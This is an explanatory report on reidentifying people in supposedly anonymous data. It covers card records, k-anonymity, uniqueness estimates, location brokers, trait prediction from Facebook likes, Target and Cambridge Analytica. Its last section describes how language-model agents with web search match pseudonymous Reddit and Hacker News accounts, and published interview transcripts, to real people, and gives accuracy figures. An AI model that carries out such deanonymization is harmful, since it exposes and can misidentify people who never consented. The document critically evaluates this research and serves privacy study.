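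De Montjoye and Pentland, another author of the card study, replied that attackers often do know. In their example, a bank shares its customers' records with a retailer that runs a loyalty scheme. The retailer can look for its own customers' purchases in the bank's file and then see what they bought elsewhere. If a customer made a few payments in cash, the attacker would just need a few more points.

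The retailer, for example, can tell which bank issued a card from the first digits of its number. The critics' argument is stronger for a stranger who has collected a few restaurant check-ins from social media, because he may not know which bank the target uses, and she may have paid with another card.

The end of the reply is less convincing. De Montjoye and Pentland wrote that "estimated probabilities of reidentification are not a useful basis for policy", but ten weeks earlier the card study had called for "a more quantitative assessment of the likelihood of reidentification".

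### Would better anonymisation have worked?

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, repeated the point about samples and added that the card study had blurred its data poorly, by applying fixed intervals, such as 15-day windows, to each column separately. An interval can contain just one person's value, and several intervals that are harmless on their own can combine into a unique record.

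Sánchez and colleagues asked for the card data to test a better method, but de Montjoye and colleagues could not share it for contractual and privacy reasons. Sánchez's team instead used records of all 3,985,166 discharges from Californian hospitals in 2009. The state had already hidden some values in rare records, so the team approximated the original file by filling the gaps at random, in proportions that the state had published. Nearly 75% of the records in this version were unique on nine characteristics, including age, sex, ZIP code, hospital and length of stay.

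They then made the file k-anonymous. Their program sorted the records by similarity, cut the sorted list into groups of *k* and replaced each value with the range found in its group. No record remained unique, and an attacker who knew all nine characteristics had a one-in-*k* chance of guessing the right record. Fixed intervals always left some unique records, and 51 people were still unique even when every column was divided into just two halves. Making the file 2-anonymous also lost less information than dividing each column into eight intervals.

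The 75% figure is probably too high, because filling gaps at random creates combinations that are rarer than the real ones. For example, it reduced the correlation between age and ethnicity from 0.36 to 0.21. This does not affect the main result, since k-anonymity removes every unique record however many there were at the start.

A more serious weakness is that a hospital stay described by nine characteristics is very different from three months of purchases. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, call the test a textbook example and say that such methods fail on modern data with many dimensions. They are right about the difference, because any purchase could identify a customer, just as any film could identify a Netflix subscriber. The Californian test also assumed that the attacker did not know the diagnosis, which had helped Sweeney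 find patients in Washington State.

Sánchez and colleagues showed that fixed intervals are a poor test of what anonymisation can do. The card study's conclusion was only that "simply coarsening" such data would probably not anonymise it, which is narrower than many of the headlines.

### Estimating uniqueness in a whole population

The disagreement about samples is partly about how to measure uniqueness. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) proposed a way to estimate from a sample how likely a person is to be unique in the whole population.

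Their program first counts how common each value is in each column, such as each age or marital status. It then measures how strongly each pair of columns is related. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that joins separate distributions using correlations like those of a bell curve, combines these into a probability *p* for any complete set of characteristics, including sets that never occur in the sample. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else shares the target's set is

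(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>.

This is the same reasoning that Golle applied to birthdays, with a probability estimated from data in place of 1/365.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations for which they had complete data. From only 1% of the records, the model estimated the share of unique people with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. Of the individuals it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, 6.7% were not. That error rate is low, though slightly higher than the model's probabilities implied (under 5%).

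Newspapers and later studies have mostly repeated another number from the abstract, that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. The calculation covers Massachusetts and gives the share of residents the model estimates would be unique, not the share anyone actually identified. It assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes correctly, that the released file contains all of them, and that the sample represents the population. The model uses only relationships between pairs of columns, so it could miss combinations that are common because of relationships among three or more columns.

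The sampling assumption matters for real files because a bank's customers or a hospital's patients are not a random selection of the public. Rocher and colleagues suggest fitting the model to census data and then applying it to the released file, but this works only for attributes that the census also records.

They also calculate how likely a match is to be correct when other people may share the target's details. For Governor Weld's ZIP code, birth date and sex, they get a 58% chance that he was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. If the file had also included his number of children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. These figures don't account for the men Sweeney had already ruled out with her incomplete voter list.

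Rocher and colleagues' formula slightly overstates the probability that a match is correct when an attacker finds someone in a small sample. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one other person in the population shares the target's characteristics, and otherwise no one does. The formula gives 75%, the average of 100% and 50%. But two people with the same characteristics are about twice as likely as one to leave a matching record in the sample. Finding a match therefore makes it more likely that the second person exists, which lowers the true probability to about 67%. The difference almost disappears when the target is very likely to be unique, which is the case they emphasise.

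### A scaling law for identification

The 2019 model needs the data itself, in a table with a limited number of columns, so it could not settle the argument about card purchases. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) instead uses the results of small experiments with an identification method to predict how well that method would work among more people.

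The predicted quantity, κ (kappa), is the share of people whom the method identifies correctly. Everyone's record is in the collection, and the attacker always guesses. If three people look the same to him, he has a one-in-three chance of identifying each of them correctly. Those chances add up to one, so every group of lookalikes contributes one correct guess on average. κ is therefore the number of distinguishable groups divided by the number of people.

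The question is how fast new groups appear as the collection grows. Rocher and colleagues describe this with a Pitman–Yor process, in which people arrive one at a time. If *n* people already form *K* groups, the next person starts a new group with probability

(α + dK) / (n + α),

and otherwise joins an existing one, usually a large one. When *d* is positive, every new group makes further new groups more likely, so unusual people keep turning up. When *d* is negative, new groups eventually run out. The average result is

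κ(n) = (1 / nd) · [ Γ(1 + α) Γ(n + d + α) / ( Γ(d + α) Γ(n + α) ) − α ],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers.

Rocher and colleagues convert α and *d* into two quantities that are easier to interpret. The entropy *h* is the average information, in bits, in what the attacker knows. The tail complexity γ measures how much of the variety comes from rare groups. It is −1 when a fixed number of groups are all equally common, 0 when rare groups thin out quickly, and 1 when rare groups form a long tail.

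Two measurements of κ at different group sizes are enough to estimate both parameters of the scaling law. In one of the paper's examples, a method correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The scaling law predicts about 21% for a group of 10,000, compared with 61% if the rate fell by another 19 points.

A simpler model shows why accuracy falls so steeply. A method that could distinguish only 2,155 equally common kinds of people would still get 98% right in a test on 100 people, because few of them would share a kind. It would get 80% right among 1,000 people and 21% among 10,000, where it could make at most 2,155 correct guesses.

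Entropy alone does not predict κ. With 40 bits of information about each of 7.53 billion people, κ is 99% if γ is 0 but only 45% if γ is 1. A slogan such as "33 bits identify anyone" rests on the assumption that all combinations are equally common.

The law fitted 476 sets of results well, including data on phone calls, shopping baskets and installed apps. For collections ten times larger than the ones measured, its typical error was 5 percentage points for exact matching on a fixed set of attributes, 4 for matching on a few points from a long record, and 10 for machine-learning methods that tolerate noise. For collections a hundred times larger, the errors were 12, 10 and 18 points.

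Rocher and colleagues also extrapolate much further, from a test on a million faces to a world population about 7,500 times as large. They predict that the face-recognition system tested would identify 62% of the world's population from a single photograph. When they checked forecasts for collections a thousand times larger than the sample, the errors were 23 to 33 percentage points, not much better than random guessing. Some of those forecasts started from very small samples, so one based on a million faces may be more accurate, but the 62% is still a rough guess.

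Vanessa Teague, who had helped to re-identify Australian medical records, reviewed the study for the journal. Her main reservation, in the published *Peer Review File*, is that κ is an average. If one person, Alice, is easy to identify in a dataset, adding thousands of people who are hard to identify would lower κ without making Alice any safer. Teague thought the maximum risk might be more useful, and that a dataset in which Alice can be identified should not be released without her consent.

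Rocher and colleagues agreed that a low κ does not prove a release is safe. They said their method cannot predict the maximum because a list of average results does not show which people are most exposed. They also added a calculation of how many people remain unique. If the data has a long tail of rare groups, that number keeps growing with the population even while the average success rate falls. The other reviewer objected that Rocher and colleagues chose the attacker's knowledge at random in their experiments, whereas real attackers know what is available online.

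Each forecast also applies to only one method, and a better method changes the curve. *Expanding the attack surface* (Tournier and de Montjoye, 2022) used machine learning to attack location and grocery data and found that accuracy fell only slowly as the dataset grew. In the review correspondence, Rocher and colleagues say that this approach raised accuracy on location data from 31.8% to 58.7%. Because κ assumes that the target is in the collection, it does not measure how often the method would name the wrong person when the target is absent.

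### From a phone's movements to a name

Location data is easier to link to a name than most other data. A phone is usually at its owner's home overnight, and property records and directories list the names of people at an address. An attacker who also knows where the phone is during working hours can often tell which member of the household owns it.

*Your Apps Know Where You Were Last Night* (Valentino-DeVries, Singer and colleagues, 2018), an investigation by *The New York Times*, showed how a regular journey can identify a phone's owner. The reporters obtained commercial location data that apps had collected from more than a million phones in the New York area and passed on without names. One phone left a house in upstate New York at about seven in the morning, travelled to a middle school 14 miles away and stayed there until late afternoon. Lisa Magrin, a maths teacher, was the only person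 who made that journey every school day.

The reporters identified Magrin from both her address and her workplace, and she let them review her record. This match is therefore better supported than the two Netflix matches, which nobody confirmed. The file listed her location more than 8,600 times over about four months, including at a Weight Watchers meeting, a dermatologist's surgery and a former boyfriend's home. One success is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the same method would be less certain for someone who lives in a large block of flats and works from home.

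Companies have continued to sell such data. In January 2025 the FTC finalised orders restricting two location brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. According to the agency, Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. The FTC accused Mobilewalla of keeping location data from auctions for advertising space even when it did not win. The order against Gravy bans most sales of data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

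That same month, hackers published a sample of data they said they had stolen from Gravy. *TechCrunch* reported that security researcher Baptiste Robert found more than 30 million location points in it and followed one device from New York to a home in Tennessee. He did not need to buy the data or persuade a broker that he had a legitimate purpose.

Cars supply similar records. A car parked outside the same house every night reveals its owner's address, much as Magrin's phone did. The FTC accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and selling them without proper consent. An order the agency finalised in January 2026 bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

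## Facebook likes: predicting traits that a person never stated

Someone looking at a Facebook profile usually knows the person's name already, but may want to learn traits that the person didn't state. Users click "like" to endorse a page, band or brand, and in 2013 likes were public by default. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested how well likes predict traits such as ethnicity, political views and sexual orientation.

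### From a table of likes to a prediction

The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality. Kosinski and colleagues had each volunteer's likes, 170 on average, and many volunteers' profile details, test scores or survey answers. They built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 liked items. They entered a 1 if the volunteer had liked the item and a 0 otherwise, and about 0.3% of the cells contained a 1.

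They then used matrix factorisation to summarise each row in 100 numbers, *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>100</sub>, or in 30 for a few traits that they knew for fewer people. Finally, they used regression to find the weights that best turned these numbers into the known trait. For a yes-or-no trait, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β<sub>1</sub>C<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>100</sub>C<sub>100</sub>,

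where *p* is the probability that the person has the trait. For a quantity such as age, the right-hand side is itself the estimate. To avoid testing the model on the people it had learned from, they split the volunteers into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part.

To check the predictions, the researchers took personality scores from a 20-question test, and politics and religion from profiles. They judged ethnicity from 7,000 profile photographs and counted a man as gay if his profile said he was interested only in men.

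For yes-or-no traits, they report the AUC (area under the curve), the same measure Zhang and colleagues used for membership inference. Here the AUC is the chance that the model gives a random person with the trait a higher score than a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Distinction | AUC | Make-up of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | 14% and 73% |
| Male or female | 0.93 | 62% female |
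| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | 4.3% gay |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% liberal |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | 2.4% gay |
| Parents together until the person was 21, or not | 0.60 | 56% together |

Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to use weaker signals from more popular pages, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Some of the best predictors have no apparent connection to the trait. Liking curly fries, for example, was associated with high intelligence. Even one random like made predictions better than chance, and each further like helped less than the one before. Avoiding the pages that name a trait is therefore not enough to keep it private.

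### What an AUC says about one person

Suppose a model gives two gay men scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three straight men scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a gay man with a straight one, and the gay man has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Kosinski and colleagues write that their model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of men, exactly one of whom is gay, so the 88% is the share of pairs the model tells apart correctly (an AUC of 0.88), not the share of men it classifies correctly. The two measures can differ. For religion, the model's AUC was 0.82. Guessing "Christian" for everybody in that sample would be right about 90% of the time but would have an AUC of only 0.5.

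An AUC measures how well a model's scores separate two groups. How often a label is wrong also depends on how common the trait is and on the score required for the label. The results below are for 10,000 men, 5% of whom have a trait, and a model with an AUC of 0.88, assuming that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Share of men without the trait whom the model labels | Men with the trait found (of 500) | Men wrongly labelled (of 9,500) | Share of labels that are wrong |
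|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 397 | 1,900 | 83% |
| 10% | 324 | 950 | 75% |
| 1% | 127 | 95 | 43% |

At the middle setting, three in four of the labels the model assigns are wrong. It classifies 89% of the men correctly overall, but a model that labelled nobody would classify 95% correctly.

A labelled man is still five times as likely as average to have the trait. That may be enough for an advertiser, who loses little by showing an advert to the wrong person. But the label is a very poor basis for a conclusion about one man, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life.

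The test was also limited to men who had stated on their profiles whom they were interested in, and no choice of threshold can fix that. Men who hide that they are gay have the most to lose from the model's predictions. They may well like different pages from men who say publicly that they are gay, and Kosinski and colleagues had no way to measure how well the model would do on them.

### Personality scores

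For traits that vary by degree, the researchers report correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. With a correlation of 0.40, predictions account for 16% of the variation between people (*Toward Psychoinformatics*). If predicted and actual scores follow bell curves, the correlation of 0.43 for openness means the model would put about 64% of people in the correct half of the population, compared with 50% by chance.

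Kosinski and colleagues say that likes are roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself, because people who took the test twice got openness scores that correlated at only 0.50. The comparison is fair, but it depends on a short and not very consistent test. For the other personality traits, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was about half the correlation between repeated tests.

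Later studies have found correlations of similar size. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis of predictions from social media that found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and another that found about 0.3 overall. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and the text of their status updates. The correlation was 0.43, which makes income about as predictable as openness.

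### People who never joined

Kosinski and colleagues hoped that companies would give users transparency and control over their own information, but that would not cover what users' friends supply. In 2013 a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of some 6 million users. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, some users then noticed phone numbers on their profiles that they had never given the company. Facebook had taken these numbers from contact lists that their friends had uploaded. A file built from other people's data in this way is known as a shadow profile.

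David Garcia, a computational social scientist, asked in a 2017 study whether a social network's data could also be used to infer facts about people who had no account. This is possible because friends tend to be alike. Suppose 5% of people have a trait. Among their friends, 20% have it too, compared with about 4% of everyone else's friends. If all that is known about a non-member is that one friend has the trait, the probability that she has it rises from 5% to 20%. If all that is known is that two friends have it, the probability is 54%. Friends without the trait lower the probability, so with two friends who have it and eight who don't, it is 22%. These figures treat each friend as independent evidence, which is not accurate for friends from the same circle.

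Garcia tested the idea on Friendster, a social network that launched in 2002 and later closed. The Internet Archive had saved its public pages. His lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, describe the design as a historical audit. He took the first 20 million users, about 3 million of whom had public profile information such as sex, marital status and relationship interests. For earlier stages of the network, he treated everyone who joined later as a non-user and predicted their traits from friends who were already members. He then checked the predictions against the profiles these people eventually created.

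The predictions improved as the network grew and as more of its members disclosed information. Garcia kept his method basic so that nobody could use it to build real profiles. He does not claim that any company makes such predictions about non-users.

An earlier study of the same archive shows that accuracy can be modest. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) used 3.4 million profiles and 11 million friendships. They varied the share of people who had already joined, and assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists. A machine-learning model then assigned each non-user to one of six combinations of sex and sexual orientation.

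With 60% of people on the network and 90% of those members sharing contacts, the model put 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend there in the correct one of six groups. The groups were very unequal in size. In a companion test on members who had stated their interests, 47% were heterosexual men. If the non-users had a similar mix, guessing "heterosexual man" every time would have been almost as accurate as the model.

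Sarigol and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. In their fitted trend, kappa rises by only 0.12 to 0.16 as the network goes from having no members to including everyone. They detected no rise for gay women. In these data, other people's decisions do affect a non-user's privacy, but the resulting profile would often be wrong.

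A person's location is probably easier to infer, because many friends live near each other. Garcia, Goel and colleagues, in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, tested this with 1,017 Twitter users and more than 68,000 of their contacts. They predicted users' locations from friends who had joined earlier and had used a mobile app that could upload contact lists. The predictions were much better than a chance baseline, and most accurate for people with many such friends. Contact lists can also reveal friendships between two non-members. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, predicted whether two non-members known to the same member were in touch with each other.

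### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known story about trait prediction comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times* article. A man complained at a Target store near Minneapolis that the company was sending his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said that she was pregnant.

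Target did have a programme to predict pregnancy. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, described it in a conference talk in 2010 and in interviews with Duhigg. He started with women who had joined Target's baby-shower registry and looked at how their purchases changed as the due date approached. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. He used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He then applied the score to every regular female shopper in Target's database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

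The evidence for the story about the teenager is much weaker. Duhigg's source was an employee who took part in the conversation, and the article doesn't establish that Pole's model produced the coupons. Eric Siegel, who chaired the conference where Pole spoke, calls the connection unsubstantiated in an extract quoted in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014). He adds that Target hid baby offers among unrelated ones, so the father should not have noticed anything. That argument is less convincing, because Duhigg writes that Target began hiding the offers after some women had reacted badly, and the coupons may have gone out before then.

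Even if the model did select her, one correct prediction is almost no evidence of its accuracy. A critique reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) points out that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers. Fathers of girls who were not pregnant had much less reason to tell anyone about the coupons. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who has built similar systems for retailers, makes the same point to Harford (2014), in *Big Data*. He thinks Target mixed its offers because it knew many of the women receiving them were not pregnant.

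The 87% chance of pregnancy in Duhigg's article comes from a Target employee's example about a made-up shopper, not from a measurement. If 4% of the women who shop at Target are pregnant at any one time, a set of purchases would have to be about 160 times as common among pregnant women as among the others to indicate an 87% chance. Some sets of purchases may be that distinctive, but neither Target nor Duhigg published the model's precision or recall.

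Target may have measured both privately, for instance by counting how many of the women on the list later bought nappies. It told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies but declined to say which. Pole's training data came from women who had volunteered their due dates, and a teenager hiding a pregnancy from her family may shop differently.

### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became famous for using Facebook data to profile American voters. The evidence differs greatly for the data it obtained, the predictions it made and the votes it supposedly changed, but some accounts don't separate the three. The fullest official account is a letter to Parliament from Britain's data protection regulator (ICO, 2020), whose staff examined 700 terabytes of material.

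The data collection is well documented. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, built an app that combined a personality quiz with access to its users' likes. About 300,000 people used it, and it also collected data on their friends. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for every person who had agreed. The friends were Facebook users with likes of their own, so Kogan could predict their personalities much as Kosinski and colleagues had done, without relying on shadow profiles.

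Kogan's company then linked the records to Cambridge Analytica's existing files by name, date of birth and location. This added personality scores to the voter ID, address and commercial data of about 30 million registered American voters. Facebook had restricted apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 and refused Kogan's request for an extension, but it let his app keep collecting data during a grace period. Facebook later paid the ICO's £500,000 penalty.

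Cambridge Analytica's predictions were less remarkable than its advertising. The company and its parent claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. An inventory from September 2015 listed 570 data points about likes for each of 30 million people, and the largest consumer file had 3,000 data points for each of 100 million. The analysts mostly used free, standard machine-learning software to score voters on partisanship and on topics such as the Bible and the National Rifle Association.

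The models had some success with the people whose data was used to train them. The ICO thought their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower", though it gave no figure, and found that some of the company's staff doubted the results. Even if the personality scores had been as accurate as the 2013 study's best, a correlation of 0.43 for openness, sorting 30 million voters into an upper and a lower half would have put about 11 million in the wrong half.

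The ICO concluded that Kogan's data was probably meant for targeted advertising, but it could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used it. It suspected that the data was used in the 2016 US presidential election. It ruled out use in the Brexit referendum because the data Kogan had passed on concerned American voters. Cambridge Analytica's limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU had used membership records of the UK Independence Party.

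Even if a campaign were proved to have used the scores, finding out whether they changed any votes would require comparing voters who saw the tailored adverts with similar voters who did not. The ICO had no such comparison. It had already acknowledged the problem in 2018, in a passage quoted by SCL, a British society for technology law, in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018): "We may never know whether individuals were unknowingly influenced".

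### Why life events are harder to predict

Kosinski and colleagues predicted traits that people already had, whereas the Fragile Families Challenge tested whether researchers could use detailed data to predict what would happen to people later. Researchers received data from a long-running study of American children and their families, covering the years up to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers hid the outcomes for part of the sample so that nobody could tune a model to them.

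*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes entries from 160 teams. Some teams worked from social theory, and others fed large numbers of variables into machine-learning models. Even the best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors.

The organisers scored the entries by R², which measures how much a model reduces the squared error compared with predicting the average for everybody. A useful model can have an R² near zero, especially when it predicts rare events. About 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. A model might pick out a high-risk tenth of families, of whom 20% are later evicted, compared with 4.4% of the rest. That could help a charity decide where to offer support, although four out of five of the high-risk families would keep their homes. The model's R² would be only about 0.04, while its AUC would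 be 0.62.

So the contrast with the likes study is partly due to the different measures, since an R² can't be compared directly with an AUC. But some contrast remains on a common scale. The lowest AUC in the 2013 study, 0.60, was for its only life event, whether the person's parents had separated. Relationship status, which can change at any time, was also harder to predict than sex or ethnicity.

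Likes can reveal people's sex, ethnicity and politics partly because these traits influence which musicians, programmes and causes people like. A hundred likes can add up to strong evidence even if each one is weak. The trait also already exists when the likes are recorded, whereas an eviction in six years' time may depend on an illness, a new landlord or a factory closure that no record from today contains. More data about a family's past helps predict only the part of the outcome that the past determines.

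For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study at length to find out what the models had missed. They conclude that such predictions can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI, and that the reasons these families' lives were hard to predict may apply widely.

Some long-term outcomes are more predictable than eviction. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used language models to analyse essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The models predicted cognitive ability and educational attainment about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Writing an essay draws on the abilities that cognitive tests and schools reward, so an essay is more directly related to these outcomes than anything in a family's file is to a future eviction.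 The results come from one generation in one country, and today's pupils may differ.

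## Pseudonymous accounts: matching people by what they write

On 4 August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches that more than 650,000 of its users had made over three months. It intended the file for researchers and had replaced each user's name with a number. iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records* reports that AOL removed the file within days and apologised. By then, other people had already copied it.

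*AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes a *New York Times* article in which reporters traced the searches of user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people called Arnold. When a reporter read her part of the list, Arnold confirmed that the searches were hers.

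Arnold's confirmation makes this match more certain than the two Netflix matches. Her searches were less reliable as a guide to her life. They included "numb fingers", according to the opening of the article in *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006), but she often looked up her friends' ailments, so a stranger could have identified her correctly and still been wrong about her health.

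The reporters read hundreds of searches and followed up the clues by hand, which would be impractical for 650,000 people. Language models can do this work for a few dollars a person, and they can also compare accounts on different websites. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues measured how often such comparisons find the right person.

### How the matching works

The method broadly follows the Netflix attack but starts from ordinary writing instead of a table of ratings. A language model first reads an account's posts and extracts what they reveal about the owner, such as a city, a job, a hobby or a political view.

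To find similar profiles, a model then converts each summary into an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For example, one summary might describe a vet in Dundee who restores harpsichords, and another someone who treats animals in eastern Scotland and complains about tuning. Their embeddings should be close, even though a method that only counts identical entries would find nothing in common. A computer can compare embeddings quickly enough to rank tens of thousands of accounts.

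The right account is often near the top of this ranking without being first. In one test it came first for about 60% of targets and was among the top 15 for about 80%. A more capable model therefore reads the top-ranked candidates and picks the most plausible one. In some versions it can also reject them all.

Finally, the attacker needs to know which matches to trust. In some tests, the model gave each match a confidence score. In another, a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible, and the researchers used the results to rank all the matches, much as chess players get ratings from their games. That ranking worked well, but it requires many targets, so it doesn't help an attacker looking for one person.

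### Hacker News and LinkedIn

To check the results, Lermen and colleagues needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They collected the accounts of Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and tried to identify the users again. They did not try to identify anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was actually anonymous.

In the first test, an agent (a language model that can search the web on its own) received a description of each user. It correctly named 226 of 338 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person for 25. It gave no name for nearly all the others, so its precision was 90%. The test cost $1 to $4 per person.

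The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. Among 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names, it got 13 right and 5 wrong. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn profiles to get advice on their CVs, it got 9 right and 1 wrong. These samples are too small to measure precision well. Getting 13 out of 18 right, for example, is consistent with a true precision of about 49% to 88%.

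The second test ran in the opposite direction. The attacker started with each of 987 named people's LinkedIn profiles and looked for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

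In another test in the same study, Lermen and colleagues varied the number of accounts to search. With all 89,000, they got 33.0% recall at 99% precision, instead of 45.1%. They don't explain the difference, but it's probably because 99% precision allows very few mistakes. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches, which allows only four wrong ones. If a second run produces one or two more confident mistakes, the attacker has to set a stricter threshold and may lose a hundred correct matches. At 90% precision, which allows about 60 mistakes, recall was nearly the same in the two tests, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

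The margin of error given for the 45.1% (42% to 48%) seems to treat the threshold as fixed, so it understates the uncertainty. A safer claim is that the method found between a third and a half of these people at 99% precision.

### Film discussions and old Reddit accounts

Few people link their pseudonymous accounts to anything, so Lermen and colleagues also split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. One test split what each person had written in Reddit's main film forum in 2024 from what they had written in five smaller film forums. The test included 9,781 people, each of whom had mentioned at least one film in both halves.

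| Films mentioned in both halves | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

These rates are far below those in the Netflix simulations, where the attacker's information came from the records themselves. Reddit users seldom give a film a score, so a language model had to estimate star ratings from the tone of their comments. Dates were vague too, because people may discuss the same film for months. Nearly half the users had only one film in common between the two halves.

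In another test, the researchers split 5,000 people's comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to find each person's later part among 10,000 candidates. This resembles the search for someone who has abandoned one account and opened another. The full method reached 67.3% recall at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision. It could use everything people had written about themselves, and each part contained at least 100 comments, so someone who posts only a few times under a new name would be much harder to find.

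### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they used AI at work. It had removed some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, many of whom talked at length about a recent project.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model with web search to look for published work that 24 scientists had mentioned in interviews. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author. In other cases, a match could only narrow the interviewee down to a paper's co-authors, so not all six matches identified one person.

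Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on interview transcripts from 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and it named 11 people. The researchers found that two of these identifications contradicted the transcripts and judged the other nine correct, but they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study. Unlike Thelma Arnold, no interviewee has confirmed a match.

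Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". That would have led many of them to think they were anonymous, whatever the consent form said. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills.

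Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, usually with high confidence. This removes random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes repeatedly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked a model five times who wrote each of a set of Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 32.6% of the comments and the correct answer every time for 25%, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were not correct. That model had no web search and a different task, so the error rate for the interviews may well be lower.

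To measure errors directly, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their own names. Volunteers could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best combinations of model and settings identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the artificial interviews.

Most of the names the models suggested were wrong. Across the six strongest set-ups, precision was 18% to 45% when Wen and Li counted every suggestion, and 89% to 97% when they counted only those the model gave with high stated confidence. When the right name had appeared in the search results but the model chose something else, it named another specific person 82% of the time, which can harm someone who never gave an interview.

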